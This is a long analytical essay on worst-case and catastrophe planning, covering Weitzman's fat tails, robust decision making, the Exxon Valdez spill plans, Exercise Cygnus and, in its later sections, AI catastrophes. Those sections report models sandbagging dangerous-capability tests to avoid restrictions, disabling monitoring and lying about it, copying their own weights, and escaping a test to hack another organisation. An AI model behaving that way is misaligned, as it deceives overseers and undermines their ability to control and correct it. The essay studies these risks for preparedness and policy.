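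He most strongly criticizes methods that reduce everything to a single probability. Break-even analysis largely avoids this criticism because the planner can compare the threshold with a wide range of opinions. The criticism would still apply to an analyst who entered one figure for the loss when experts disagreed about what the loss would include.

### Losses without a limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that expected loss can fail as a measure for catastrophes such as extreme climate change. His "dismal theorem" concerns hazards with fat tails. Legal Planet notes that fat tails are common in systems with feedback. For example, warming can melt ice, exposing darker ground or water that absorbs more heat.

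The theorem also depends on how much people suffer as they become poorer. Suppose that halving everyone's consumption does 1,000 units of harm, and that each further halving does twice as much harm as the one before. The table compares a thin tail, in which each worse outcome is a tenth as likely as the one before, with a fat tail, in which it is half as likely. Each contribution is an outcome's harm multiplied by its probability.

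| Consumption falls to | Total harm | Probability (thin tail) | Contribution | Probability (fat tail) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 7,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.07 | 1 in 4,000 | 1.75 |
| 1/16 | 15,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 1 in 8,000 | 1.875 |

With the thin tail, the contributions from successive rows shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds about 1.4. With the fat tail, each row adds nearly 2, so the total grows without limit. If L is unlimited, the break-even probability is zero, and any precaution that reduces the danger seems worth any price.

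Weitzman expected fat tails because scientists have only limited evidence of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. They are uncertain about the spread of possible values as well as the average, and allowing for both uncertainties makes extreme values more likely than a normal curve would suggest.

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm has any upper bound, the expected loss is finite. Nordhaus also found the implied human preferences implausible, because people would pay almost everything they have to remove a tiny chance of total ruin. By the same reasoning, people would have to spend without limit to prevent asteroid strikes and every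 other conceivable catastrophe, which nobody could afford. He added that governments can learn about the climate and change their policies before the worst happens.

Nordhaus is right that the infinite result depends on strong assumptions, and Weitzman did not think society should spend everything on the climate. But a finite answer can still depend heavily on where the analyst stops. In the fat-tailed example, the four rows add up to about 6. If the analyst continues to the tenth row, where consumption is about a thousandth of its present level, the total is 18. That would justify three times as much spending, although nobody has learned anything new about the hazard. A planner might calculate expected loss to avoid choosing a worst case, but that choice still determines the result.

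### Plans that work in many futures

In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out a different approach, called robust decision making, for finding plans that do tolerably well across many possible futures, even if they are not the best in any of them. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for the conditions that make it fail, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They consider probabilities mainly at the end, when they ask whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

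A hypothetical town can protect itself from the sea by building a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall with foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later. The table gives the total cost of construction and flood damage in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Sea rises 0.5 metres | Sea rises 1 metre | Sea rises 2 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 20 | 220 | 520 |
| High wall | 150 | 150 | 150 |
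| Low wall that can be raised | 40 | 100 | 170 |

Under maximin, the town would build the high wall, because its worst outcome is 150 rather than 170. The high wall would save 20 in the most extreme future but waste 110 in the mildest. The wall that can be raised is never more than 20 worse than the best plan. It also has the lowest expected cost unless the town is more than 71 per cent sure of the 2-metre rise or more than 85 per cent sure of the half-metre one. Nobody could reasonably be that sure of either, so the planners can choose without agreeing on the probabilities.

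RAND researchers have used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier east of Los Angeles. They found that its long-term plan did badly if the region became much drier, climate change cut its imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local aquifer. The agency could greatly reduce this weakness by watching for these changes and, if they came, taking extra measures such as saving more water.

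The results still depend on which futures the analysts include and what they count as tolerable, and the simulations don't test a plan against any disaster the analysts leave out. If a plan fails in 50 of 1,000 simulated futures, readers may take this for a 5 per cent chance of failure, although the analysts chose the futures to cover a wide range, not to reflect how likely each one is.

Plans that change over time also work only when there is enough warning. A town can raise its sea wall over several decades as the sea rises, but a tsunami arrives before a power plant can move its generators uphill. Planners have to spend most of the money before a sudden disaster, so they can rely only on the break-even probability and their best judgement of whether the real probability is higher.

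## Writing a worst-case plan that can be carried out

Once a government or company agrees to pay for a precaution, someone has to write down who will do what, and with which equipment. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke studied fantasy documents, plans that only reassure the public. On his website, he says the book is about managers and experts who think they can rebuild society after a nuclear war, evacuate huge numbers of people after a meltdown, or clean up enormous oil spills.

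The US Postal Service, for example, had a plan for operating after a nuclear war. Mauro Guillén of the Wharton School describes it in a review that Clarke reproduces. Officials had settled the lines of command, named replacements for anyone who might be killed and listed the available transport. In the early 1980s members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

Another of Clarke's cases is the plan to evacuate part of Long Island if the nuclear plant at Shoreham had an accident. Electricity companies often deal with storms, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on what had worked in natural disasters. Clarke thinks nuclear accidents have too little in common with natural disasters for this to work. A bus driver who would stay at work during a storm might go home to collect their children if radiation were spreading. The plan also failed to reassure its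 audience, and the county and state governments refused to take part in it. The finished plant never went into commercial service.

### The Exxon Valdez

The best evidence comes from an oil spill in Alaska. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) draws on interviews Clarke held there a few months later. Tankers loaded oil at the port of Valdez and carried it out through Prince William Sound. Alyeska, owned by seven oil companies, ran the pipeline and the terminal and was responsible for the first response to a spill.

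Alyeska's plan for the Sound was 248 pages long, and about two-thirds of it consisted of maps and equipment lists. The company thought the most likely spill from a tanker in 30 years was 1,000 barrels, or 42,000 gallons. It described its response to spills of 4,000 and 200,000 barrels, but included the larger one only because state regulators insisted. The description of the response to the larger spill took up two pages and opened with a statement that such a spill was highly unlikely.

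Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef and lost about 260,000 barrels. Alyeska had imagined a spill of nearly that size in the same stretch of water.

| | Alyeska's large-spill scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 8.4 million gallons | Nearly 11 million gallons |
| First equipment at the ship | Within 5 hours | After more than 10 hours |
| Wind | 5 knots | Calm at first, then 70 miles an hour on the third day |
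| Chemicals to disperse the oil | Aircraft would bring them from Arizona | 4,000 gallons on hand, when nearly 500,000 were needed |
| Oil removed from the water | 50 per cent | About 1.5 per cent before the storm |

Alyeska's response barge was under repair, and workers had to reload 7,000 feet of boom, the floating barrier that holds oil in place. At least 35 hours passed before anyone put boom around the ship.

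In *Adequacy of Preparation and Response Related to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, Rezendes (1989) explained to Congress why so little was ready. Rezendes worked for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Alyeska had assembled people and equipment for a spill of 42,000 to 84,000 gallons, less than 1 per cent of the actual one, and expected to bring in the rest from outside. In 1981 it had disbanded its full-time response team and given the work to employees with other duties. Nobody had held a field exercise for a major spill.

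A faster response would have helped, but it could not have produced the result in the plan. Coast Guard officials said that responders typically recover 10 to 15 per cent of the oil from a major spill at best. GAO's *Adequacy of Preparation and Response to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989) quotes an expert who estimated that responders could have recovered only 35 to 45 per cent, even in ideal conditions and with all the extra equipment that Alyeska had acquired by that August.

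Alyeska replied, in a defence on file with the Alaska Legislature, that it had told everyone who reviewed the plan that even a 4,000-barrel spill in the best conditions would leave oil on the shore. This weakens the charge that the company deceived its regulators, but it also means the regulators approved the plan knowing it would not protect the coast.

About 8,700 tankers had crossed the Sound in 12 years without a serious spill, which reassured both regulators and companies. But even if a disastrous spill happened there once every ten years on average, there would be a 30 per cent chance of going 12 years without one. Clarke says officials used a "disqualification heuristic", a habit of filtering out bad news and highlighting good news. When the Coast Guard's Vice-Admiral Clyde Robbins heard about the accident, he said, "That's impossible. We have the perfect system."

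### Signs of a fantasy document

People who write fantasy documents usually have no relevant experience. The American Petroleum Institute admitted in June 1989 that nobody anywhere had effectively contained a major oil spill. Inexperience alone doesn't make a plan bad, since nobody has experience of an unprecedented disaster, but planners without experience need other evidence for their figures.

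Planners often take their figures from a smaller event. Alyeska's large-spill scenario involved fifty times as much oil as its small one, yet the company assumed the same calm sea and perfect communications, and a lighter wind. Responders cannot deal with fifty times as much oil by working fifty times as long, because the oil keeps spreading while they work.

Another sign is capacity that nobody has tested, or that failed a test without any consequence. Alyeska held some exercises, and after one of them a reviewer warned that the company's coordinator needed to be at the site of a spill. According to the US Department of Transportation and EPA's *A Report to the President* (1989), when the Exxon Valdez spilled oil, the coordinator did not go to the ship with the Coast Guard.

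Finally, the main audience for a plan is often a regulator whose approval the company needs, and when oversight is weak, the company can get that approval without buying more response equipment. Alaska's environment department approved the spill plans for more than 450 tankers, barges, terminals and other facilities, and had no full-time response teams of its own. GAO later found that the agencies overseeing the pipeline had relied on Alyeska to police itself and had never made it demonstrate that it could handle a large spill.

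### Why Clarke still wants worst-case plans

Clarke asks organisations to think harder about the worst, yet his research shows that they often respond by writing useless plans. Guillén also criticises him for wavering over whether fantasy documents have no effect or increase the danger by making people less vigilant. The US Department of Transportation and EPA thought the Alaskan plans had arguably reinforced "a dangerous complacency". That is plausible, but Alyeska might have disbanded its response team even without a plan, and nobody has compared Valdez with a similar port that had no plan.

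Clarke's solution is for organisations to admit what they cannot do. After the Gulf of Mexico spill of 2010, he told Grist that there is no effective response to a large spill on the open sea. He recalled a man who quietly agreed with him after a conference, but added that "we kind of have to pretend that we can do something about it." A company that admitted this would give its opponents a political opportunity, and the public could then decide whether to accept the risk, charge the company more for it or reject it.

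An honest worst-case plan for Prince William Sound would have focused on preventing spills. Radar covered less than half of the tanker's route because officials had rejected full coverage, partly to save money. Tugs escorted tankers only through the narrowest part. The ship had a single hull, and a Coast Guard study later estimated that a double hull could have reduced the spill by up to 60 per cent. Imagining a huge spill was useful only if someone then compared the cost of full radar coverage, longer escorts and double hulls with the likely results of a clean-up.

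Clarke does not think all plans are fantasies. He told Grist that the chemical industry generally plans quite well and that airlines are first-rate, partly because pilots can report dangers anonymously without fear of punishment. Airlines also fly every day, so they find many faults before anyone dies.

Outside pressure can also make an organization supply the people and equipment a plan needs. After the spill, Alaska ordered Alyeska to prepare for a 10-million-gallon spill, keep at least 12 responders on duty around the clock, and provide two escort vessels for every loaded tanker. The company had 38 days to comply or risk the closure of its terminal.

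### Disorganizing for disaster

Clarke also wants to change who holds the equipment and makes the decisions. He said that central command and control "doesn't work. It never has." He told the University of Chicago Press that people should assume organisations will fail them, and that governments should move resources down to the places where people live and work. He calls this "disorganizing for disaster". In a plane crash or an office fire, the first person to help will be whoever is in the next seat or cubicle.

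One of his examples from the spill is Sawmill Bay, which has an important salmon hatchery. Alyeska had planned to protect the bay with boom within six hours of a 4,000-barrel spill, but for several days no major organisation did. Fishers from Cordova asked Exxon and then the state for help. When neither acted, they pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay.

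A defender of central command would point out that the fishers could not have emptied the ship, which still held more than 40 million gallons of oil and might have capsized if it had floated off the reef. That took other large ships and specialist crews. Someone also had to decide which of the other bays would get the few skimmers available, and if every village had bid for its own boom, the poorest would probably have gone without. The existing plans did not refer to one another or settle who was in charge, so Rezendes wanted a single leader, preferably in the federal government, to make sure that preparations were adequate.

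Clarke thinks the responders had too much organisation. Their plans contained directions for more than a dozen agencies, but people still waited for permission. One official told him it was like a pilot losing an engine and radioing the airline's chief executive to ask what to do.

That comparison suggests a compromise, because a pilot can act alone in an emergency but depends on an airline for training and on controllers to clear a runway. Fishers could keep boom in their own harbour, with authority to use it at once, while a central agency bought the expensive equipment and decided where to send it. The leader Rezendes proposes would do most of the work before a spill, so the proposal conflicts with Clarke's less than it first appears. Clarke goes too far in saying that central command has never worked. The fishers were themselves quite well organised, and raised money and imported equipment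 together.

### Planning for one disaster or for many

Alyeska's plan dealt with one kind of disaster. All-hazards planning means preparing capacities that are useful in many kinds of emergency, rather than writing a separate plan for each. After a flood, a chemical leak or an outbreak of disease, officials have to warn the public, find hospital beds and keep communications working. A city can practise these tasks together, and its staff will perform them in small emergencies as well as rare ones.

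But a general capacity may not fit the emergency. A school hall full of camp beds helps people who have lost their homes in a flood, but in an epidemic it could spread the disease. After a chemical leak, people may be safer at home with the windows shut. Some emergencies also need things that have little other use, such as oil skimmers or a particular vaccine.

After 9/11, the US Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which were terrorist attacks. Around 2010, FEMA tried to combine the two approaches in a "meta-scenario", also called the "maximum of maximums". Its planners looked at several catastrophes and took the highest figure for each kind of need. In the resulting scenario, a disaster strikes without warning, affects 7 million people across 25,000 square miles, kills 190,000 in the first hours, and leaves 265,000 needing emergency medical care.

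The planners could then ask how many doctors, beds or litres of water the country would need without deciding what had caused the disaster. The United States has roughly 900,000 hospital beds, and about a third are empty on an ordinary day. If half of the 265,000 casualties needed a bed, they would fill more than 40 per cent of the empty ones. FEMA concluded that the government could not cope alone and would have to rely on businesses, charities and the survivors, and this conclusion is close to Clarke's view.

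However, the meta-scenario affects less than 1 per cent of the country, so the plan depends on help from the rest. In a pandemic, every region might need help at the same time. No one has shown that the country could meet the figures either, so a plan based on them could become another fantasy document.

### Wildavsky on resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case for broad capacities. He compared anticipation, preventing particular dangers before they do harm, with resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers and recover. He favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger and prevent it safely, as with most vaccines. Where they can't predict it, he thought they would waste money on the wrong defences and should instead keep knowledge, wealth and other resources they could use against whatever came.

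Suppose one of 100 equally harmful threats will occur, and a government can afford complete protection against ten of them. If its planners have no idea which threat will occur, they have a 10 per cent chance of protecting against it. For the same money, they could build general capacities that reduce the harm from any of the threats by 30 per cent, which would avert three times as much harm on average. Protecting against specific threats is better only if the planners can pick ten that have more than a 30 per cent chance of including the one that occurs.

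This reasoning assumes that people can recover from the harm that remains. Resilience works by learning from failures, so it is a poor strategy where the first failure is irreversible. No emergency service could remove the oil-eating bacterium once it had spread through the oceans. Wildavsky replied that people are too quick to demand proof of safety before anyone tries something new, and so lose the knowledge and wealth that trials would have produced. That is a good argument against banning whatever might conceivably go wrong, but a much weaker one against a cheap precaution such as keeping the bacterium in closed tanks.

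### What Exercise Cygnus found

People can discover many of a plan's faults by trying to use it. The UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes a national rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, in which more than 950 people took part from 18 to 20 October 2016. They acted as though the outbreak was in its seventh week and might cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths, fewer than in the official worst case.

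The published version of the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. It identified 22 lessons under four headings. The government needed an overall account of how its parts would work together, and laws that would let services relax their normal rules. It also needed a better understanding of how the public would react, and a way to expand services when demand rose.

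Hospitals planned to make room by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that care services could take them, as East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020) reports. Care services were already under pressure, and many of their own staff would be ill. This problem appeared only when people from different services compared their plans. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, many without a Covid test.

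The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that ministers accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on them "have been taken forward", but according to evidence at the Covid inquiry, officials had completed only eight by 2020. They had drafted emergency legislation, which ministers used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act, but had not replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, which the evaluators had suggested reviewing. Work on expanding social care was apparently unfinished too. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away, and the board overseeing the pandemic work did not meet for about a year.

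The wording of the lessons made delay easier. Cygnus Reports, a campaign that sought the release of Britain's pandemic exercise reports, complains that most of the reports rarely attach specific, achievable objectives to their lessons. An official told to understand public reactions better has no deadline and no way to know when the task is done. By contrast, a recommendation from Exercise Pica, held about a year before Covid, was that family doctors consult patients remotely, which a surgery can arrange and test.

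An exercise also tests only what its designers include. Cygnus did not cover pandemics other than influenza or ways to stop a disease from spreading widely, so the participants could have performed perfectly without anyone noticing that Britain had no large system for tracing the contacts of infected people.

### A checklist for judging a plan

Someone who has to judge a plan without holding an exercise can put these questions to its authors:

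- How large an event could you handle today, with the people and equipment you already have? If you need outside help, who has agreed to provide it, and how long would it take to arrive?
- Has anyone ever achieved the response times and recovery rates in the plan? If so, how large was the event?
- What if it happens at night, in a storm, while the person in charge is away? Which single change would make the plan fail?
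- Who else is counting on the same ambulances, aircraft or care-home beds?
- Who can act in the first hour without asking permission? Who decides when two places need the same equipment?
- What went wrong in the last exercise? Who is correcting it, by what date and with what money?
- Which parts of the disaster can you do nothing about once it has started, and what are you doing to prevent them?
- Which people outside your organisation have checked the plan, and would they suffer if it failed? A citizens' council now reviews the spill plans for Prince William Sound. In PWSRCAC's *Amendment to industry’s plan for preventing and responding to oil spills approved*, its director asks for enough detail "so that commitments do not get lost or weakened in the future."

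## Which AI catastrophes to prepare for

Alyeska knew it was planning for an oil spill, but people who plan for disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI) still disagree about which ones to prepare for. They worry mainly about general-purpose systems such as the models behind ChatGPT, and increasingly about AI agents, which can run programs and use websites without a person approving each step.

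*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) defines an AI catastrophe as one on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. Four possibilities deserve separate treatment: an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure, a biological weapon made with AI's help, an AI system that escapes control but does limited damage, and a permanent loss of human control. The evidence for them differs so much that a planner can accept one without accepting the others.

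### How AI differs from earlier hazards

No AI disaster of that size has happened, so planners can't use past frequency to estimate how likely one is. Reactor engineers had the same problem in 1955, but they knew how much radioactive material a reactor contained, which limited how much it could release. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on the harm AI could cause.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly, whereas TEPCO could have learned from a tsunami more than eleven centuries old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, estimates the length of hacking tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two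 later models exceeded even that trend. Over a year, tasks would become almost three times as long at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second. A reassuring test result is therefore weak evidence about models released a year later.

Unlike a floodwall, an AI model may behave differently when someone inspects it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

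Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and their tests would expose a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the model often recognises the tests, so that they would expose it only 40 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 6 per cent.

Unlike the earlier disasters, the worst AI scenarios might also leave no survivors able to investigate and rebuild. Even for less severe scenarios, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues against waiting for proof because protections take time to develop.

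AI is in one respect easier to deal with than the weather, because only a small number of companies build the most advanced models, and a government can regulate them. It has much less power over "open-weight" models, because anyone can download them and the copies can't be recalled.

### An attack on infrastructure

AI already helps criminals and government hackers break into computers. In one competition, an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an AI developer that reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions.

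AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One network imitates a company's and takes 32 steps to defeat, and the other, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and defeated the company network in 6 of 10.

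These networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them. Nobody has shown that AI would let an attacker breach a real electricity grid's defences and keep the power off long enough to kill many people. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and it is not clear which side will benefit more.

An engineer can rule out some of these disasters at a particular site. If a waterworks' pumps physically cannot deliver a poisonous dose of chlorine, no hacker can make them do so. Nobody can give that assurance for a whole country's power and water. The demonstrated steps justify planning for a long power cut, and the plan would also be useful after a storm.

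### Help with a biological weapon

The largest experiment on novices found little benefit from AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and half could also use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

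Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. With so few successes, the experiment had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

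Some of the failures seem to have come from the models' advice rather than the participants' lab skills. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the records of one task, in which 12 people in the AI group succeeded. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had asked for the right materials, so most seemed to have failed in the lab work itself. But notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and that the models had often given wrong advice. The success rate for the lab work was therefore up to 41 per cent (12 of 29), not 21 per cent (12 of 56). Those 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the others might have done worse even with good advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, which makes the trial less reassuring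 than it was.

Experts disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) consider it a weak defence in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Researchers quoted in Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* say that ordinary people still lack the skill, and that the equipment and materials cost tens of thousands of dollars. Other specialists worry more about organisations that already have laboratories, a danger that an experiment on students cannot measure. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies the expertise these organisations already have.

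Nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole path from an AI model to a working weapon, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also finds no public evidence of an AI agent starting such a project on its own. Larger trials could nearly rule out that current models significantly help novices, but that finding would hold only until better models appeared. Reliable screening of synthetic DNA orders would close one route to a weapon regardless of what the models could do.

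In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had reached the company's danger threshold. Its existing tests had not shown this. Such caution is a sensible use of possibilistic thinking if the safeguards impose little burden, though filters that are too strict also obstruct medical research. Governments have a firmer reason to prepare for epidemics themselves, since these can also arise without AI.

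### A system outside control, with limited damage

Researchers define loss of control in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies it when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately and the consequences could be catastrophic. A smaller incident might meet neither definition and still cause serious harm.

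In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Such instructions encourage extreme behaviour, so these tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what they usually do. Stronger evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed what CNAS calls the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test and hacking into another organisation.

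It is therefore too late to rule out a limited incident, but it is still unproven that one could cause billions of dollars of damage before anyone stopped it. Whether it could depends largely on what people connect the system to and permit it to do. A program that manages payments might be able to empty a bank account, which is impossible for one that can only answer questions about train times. Companies can rule out some disasters by withholding access, if the barriers around the system work. Of the four possibilities, this one most deserves a response plan now.

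### Permanent loss of control

For people to lose control permanently, AI systems would need the ability to defeat human resistance, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to the outside world. Researchers have demonstrated parts of the first two. In one experiment, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) to new servers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025, concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in realistic conditions, such as passing identity checks to rent computers. It also described agents that lost track of long tasks, though AISI's later results weaken that reassurance.

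Some experts think that AI systems could cause human extinction, while others think the systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In Betz's terms, this is a possibility that nobody has verified or falsified, like the rapid collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs. Extinction caused by AI also meets Hansson's criteria for seriousness, as the oil-eating bacterium did.

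AI's physical dependence on people is the best candidate for ruling out extinction. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists what AI systems would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. Today people run the power stations and factories, so a system that harmed them would soon stop working. But people might not be able to coordinate a shutdown, or might depend on AI too heavily to go through with one. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends physical switches under human control and other safeguards that even a far more intelligent system could not bypass. Checking for these safeguards is a more useful test than asking experts whether they find extinction plausible, because engineers can inspect a switch.

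No response plan can help once control is permanently lost. Planners can only make that loss less likely, and they have to decide how much reducing the risk is worth.

### A response team and a halt to training

The break-even formula shows why a cheap precaution is easier to justify than an expensive one. A cheap precaution could be a government team that investigates AI incidents and helps contain them, and an expensive one could be a long halt to training the most advanced models. The figures in the table are illustrative. The cost of the halt is mostly the value of benefits people would go without, and the loss from extinction is calculated as $1 million for each of 8 billion people.

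| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss | Share averted | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response team | $50 million | $10 billion (limited incident) | 10% | 5% |
| Response team | $50 million | $1 trillion (major attack or epidemic) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Halt | $500 billion | $1 trillion (major attack or epidemic) | 50% | 100% |
| Halt | $500 billion | $8,000 trillion (extinction) | 50% | 0.0125% |
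| Halt | $500 billion | $8,000 trillion (extinction) | 5% | 0.125% |

The team pays for itself if it faces one $10 billion incident every 20 years and averts a tenth of the damage. Since agents have already escaped from a test, few people could confidently say that such incidents are rarer than that. Someone who considers extinction impossible could still support the team. But the team needs the authority and skill to avert that much damage, and without them it would not be worth $50 million.

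Real precautions can cost about this much. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab. If the government spends the money over five years, and the lab would prevent 1 per cent of the losses from a £300 billion epidemic, the lab breaks even when the yearly chance of such an epidemic is about 1 in 150. The lab is also supposed to help develop medicines and vaccines, which would be valuable even if nobody tried to make a weapon.

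The halt makes sense only if it prevents something close to extinction, so the case for it depends on whose estimate of that risk one believes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, these are annual chances of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000. If a halt would avert half the danger, it breaks even when the annual chance of extinction is 1 in 8,000, so it is justified on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. If it would avert only a twentieth of the danger, because other countries kept developing AI, it is not justified on either estimate. A halt by the most careful developers might even increase the danger if less careful ones took the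 lead.

These answers also depend on the value assigned to the loss. Counting future generations, for example, could justify a halt at almost any probability, the same problem Weitzman found with unlimited losses. The bare possibility of extinction is therefore not enough to decide whether to halt training.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone should use those forecasts. In their 2024 essay, "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy", they considered three ways to estimate a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, but human extinction has no precedent. They can use a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. Or they can use their own judgement, but nobody can check whether people who predict elections well are also good at predicting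 extinction.

This is a strong objection to treating 3 per cent as a measurement, and it is close to Clarke's complaint about large disasters. It applies equally to the claim that the chance is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, and the response team is one such policy. Advocates of a halt can reply that refusing to halt is also a decision that depends on a judgement about the danger.

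"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. People would then have time to notice and correct problems. The paper favours resilience over restrictions on who may build powerful models, and warns that such restrictions could leave a few companies in charge and create single points of failure.

Slow adoption gives much less protection against attackers, who don't need a hospital or a bank to adopt their tools. The models that escaped in July 2026 did so during a test, before any customer's caution could matter. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, like Wildavsky's, also depends on people being able to recover from the first failure. Their argument is therefore strongest for infrastructure attacks and limited incidents, and weakest for permanent loss of control.

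The disagreement affects practical preparations less than one might expect. Gruetzemacher takes permanent loss of control seriously but also favours building resilience, such as by securing food and medicine supplies, partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development.

### Probability neglect and the cost of caution

Critics can also accuse AI planners of probability neglect, since extinction is vivid and its probability unknown. The charge is fair against anyone who says that extinction would be so bad that any chance of it justifies any precaution. It does not fit people who support a halt because they think the chance is 10 or 20 per cent. They may be overestimating the probability, but they are taking it into account. One way to tell the two groups apart is to ask advocates how low the probability would have to fall before they changed their minds, and opponents should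 likewise say how high it would have to rise before they changed theirs.

Precautions against AI have their own worst cases. A long halt could delay a treatment that would have saved millions of people. Strict limits on hacking advice can stop defenders from finding flaws before attackers do. To enforce a halt, somebody would have to inspect data centres around the world and decide who could train a model, and a government with that power could abuse it. But power could also become concentrated without a halt, if one company or country won the race to build the best systems. So the danger of concentrated power is more a reason to design controls carefully than a decisive argument against them.

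Caution can also protect the technology. CNAS argues that a catastrophe could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power.

The most dangerous precautions are those officials would take during an emergency. For the worst incidents, Gruetzemacher contemplates shutting down electricity and accepts that this would do catastrophic damage, so acting on a false alarm would cause a catastrophe. For accidents that involve no hostile system, he also recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These are less disruptive and easy to reset, so officials could tolerate far more false alarms.

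## What governments have in place for an AI emergency

An official can trip a circuit-breaker only if someone reports that an AI system is causing trouble and the law lets the official act. Governments have made more progress on reporting than on legal powers. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, counts three jurisdictions that require companies to report AI incidents: California, New York and the European Union. It adds that "reporting is not response". A report can reach an office that has no plan, no engineers and no authority over the company that sent it.

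The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | AI in national emergency planning | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Officials must monitor AI security, but AI is not a listed type of emergency | 1 to 4 hours for serious cyber incidents | General power to suspend business activity |
| United States (federal) | No dedicated plan | "Immediately", but with no statute behind it | None written for AI |
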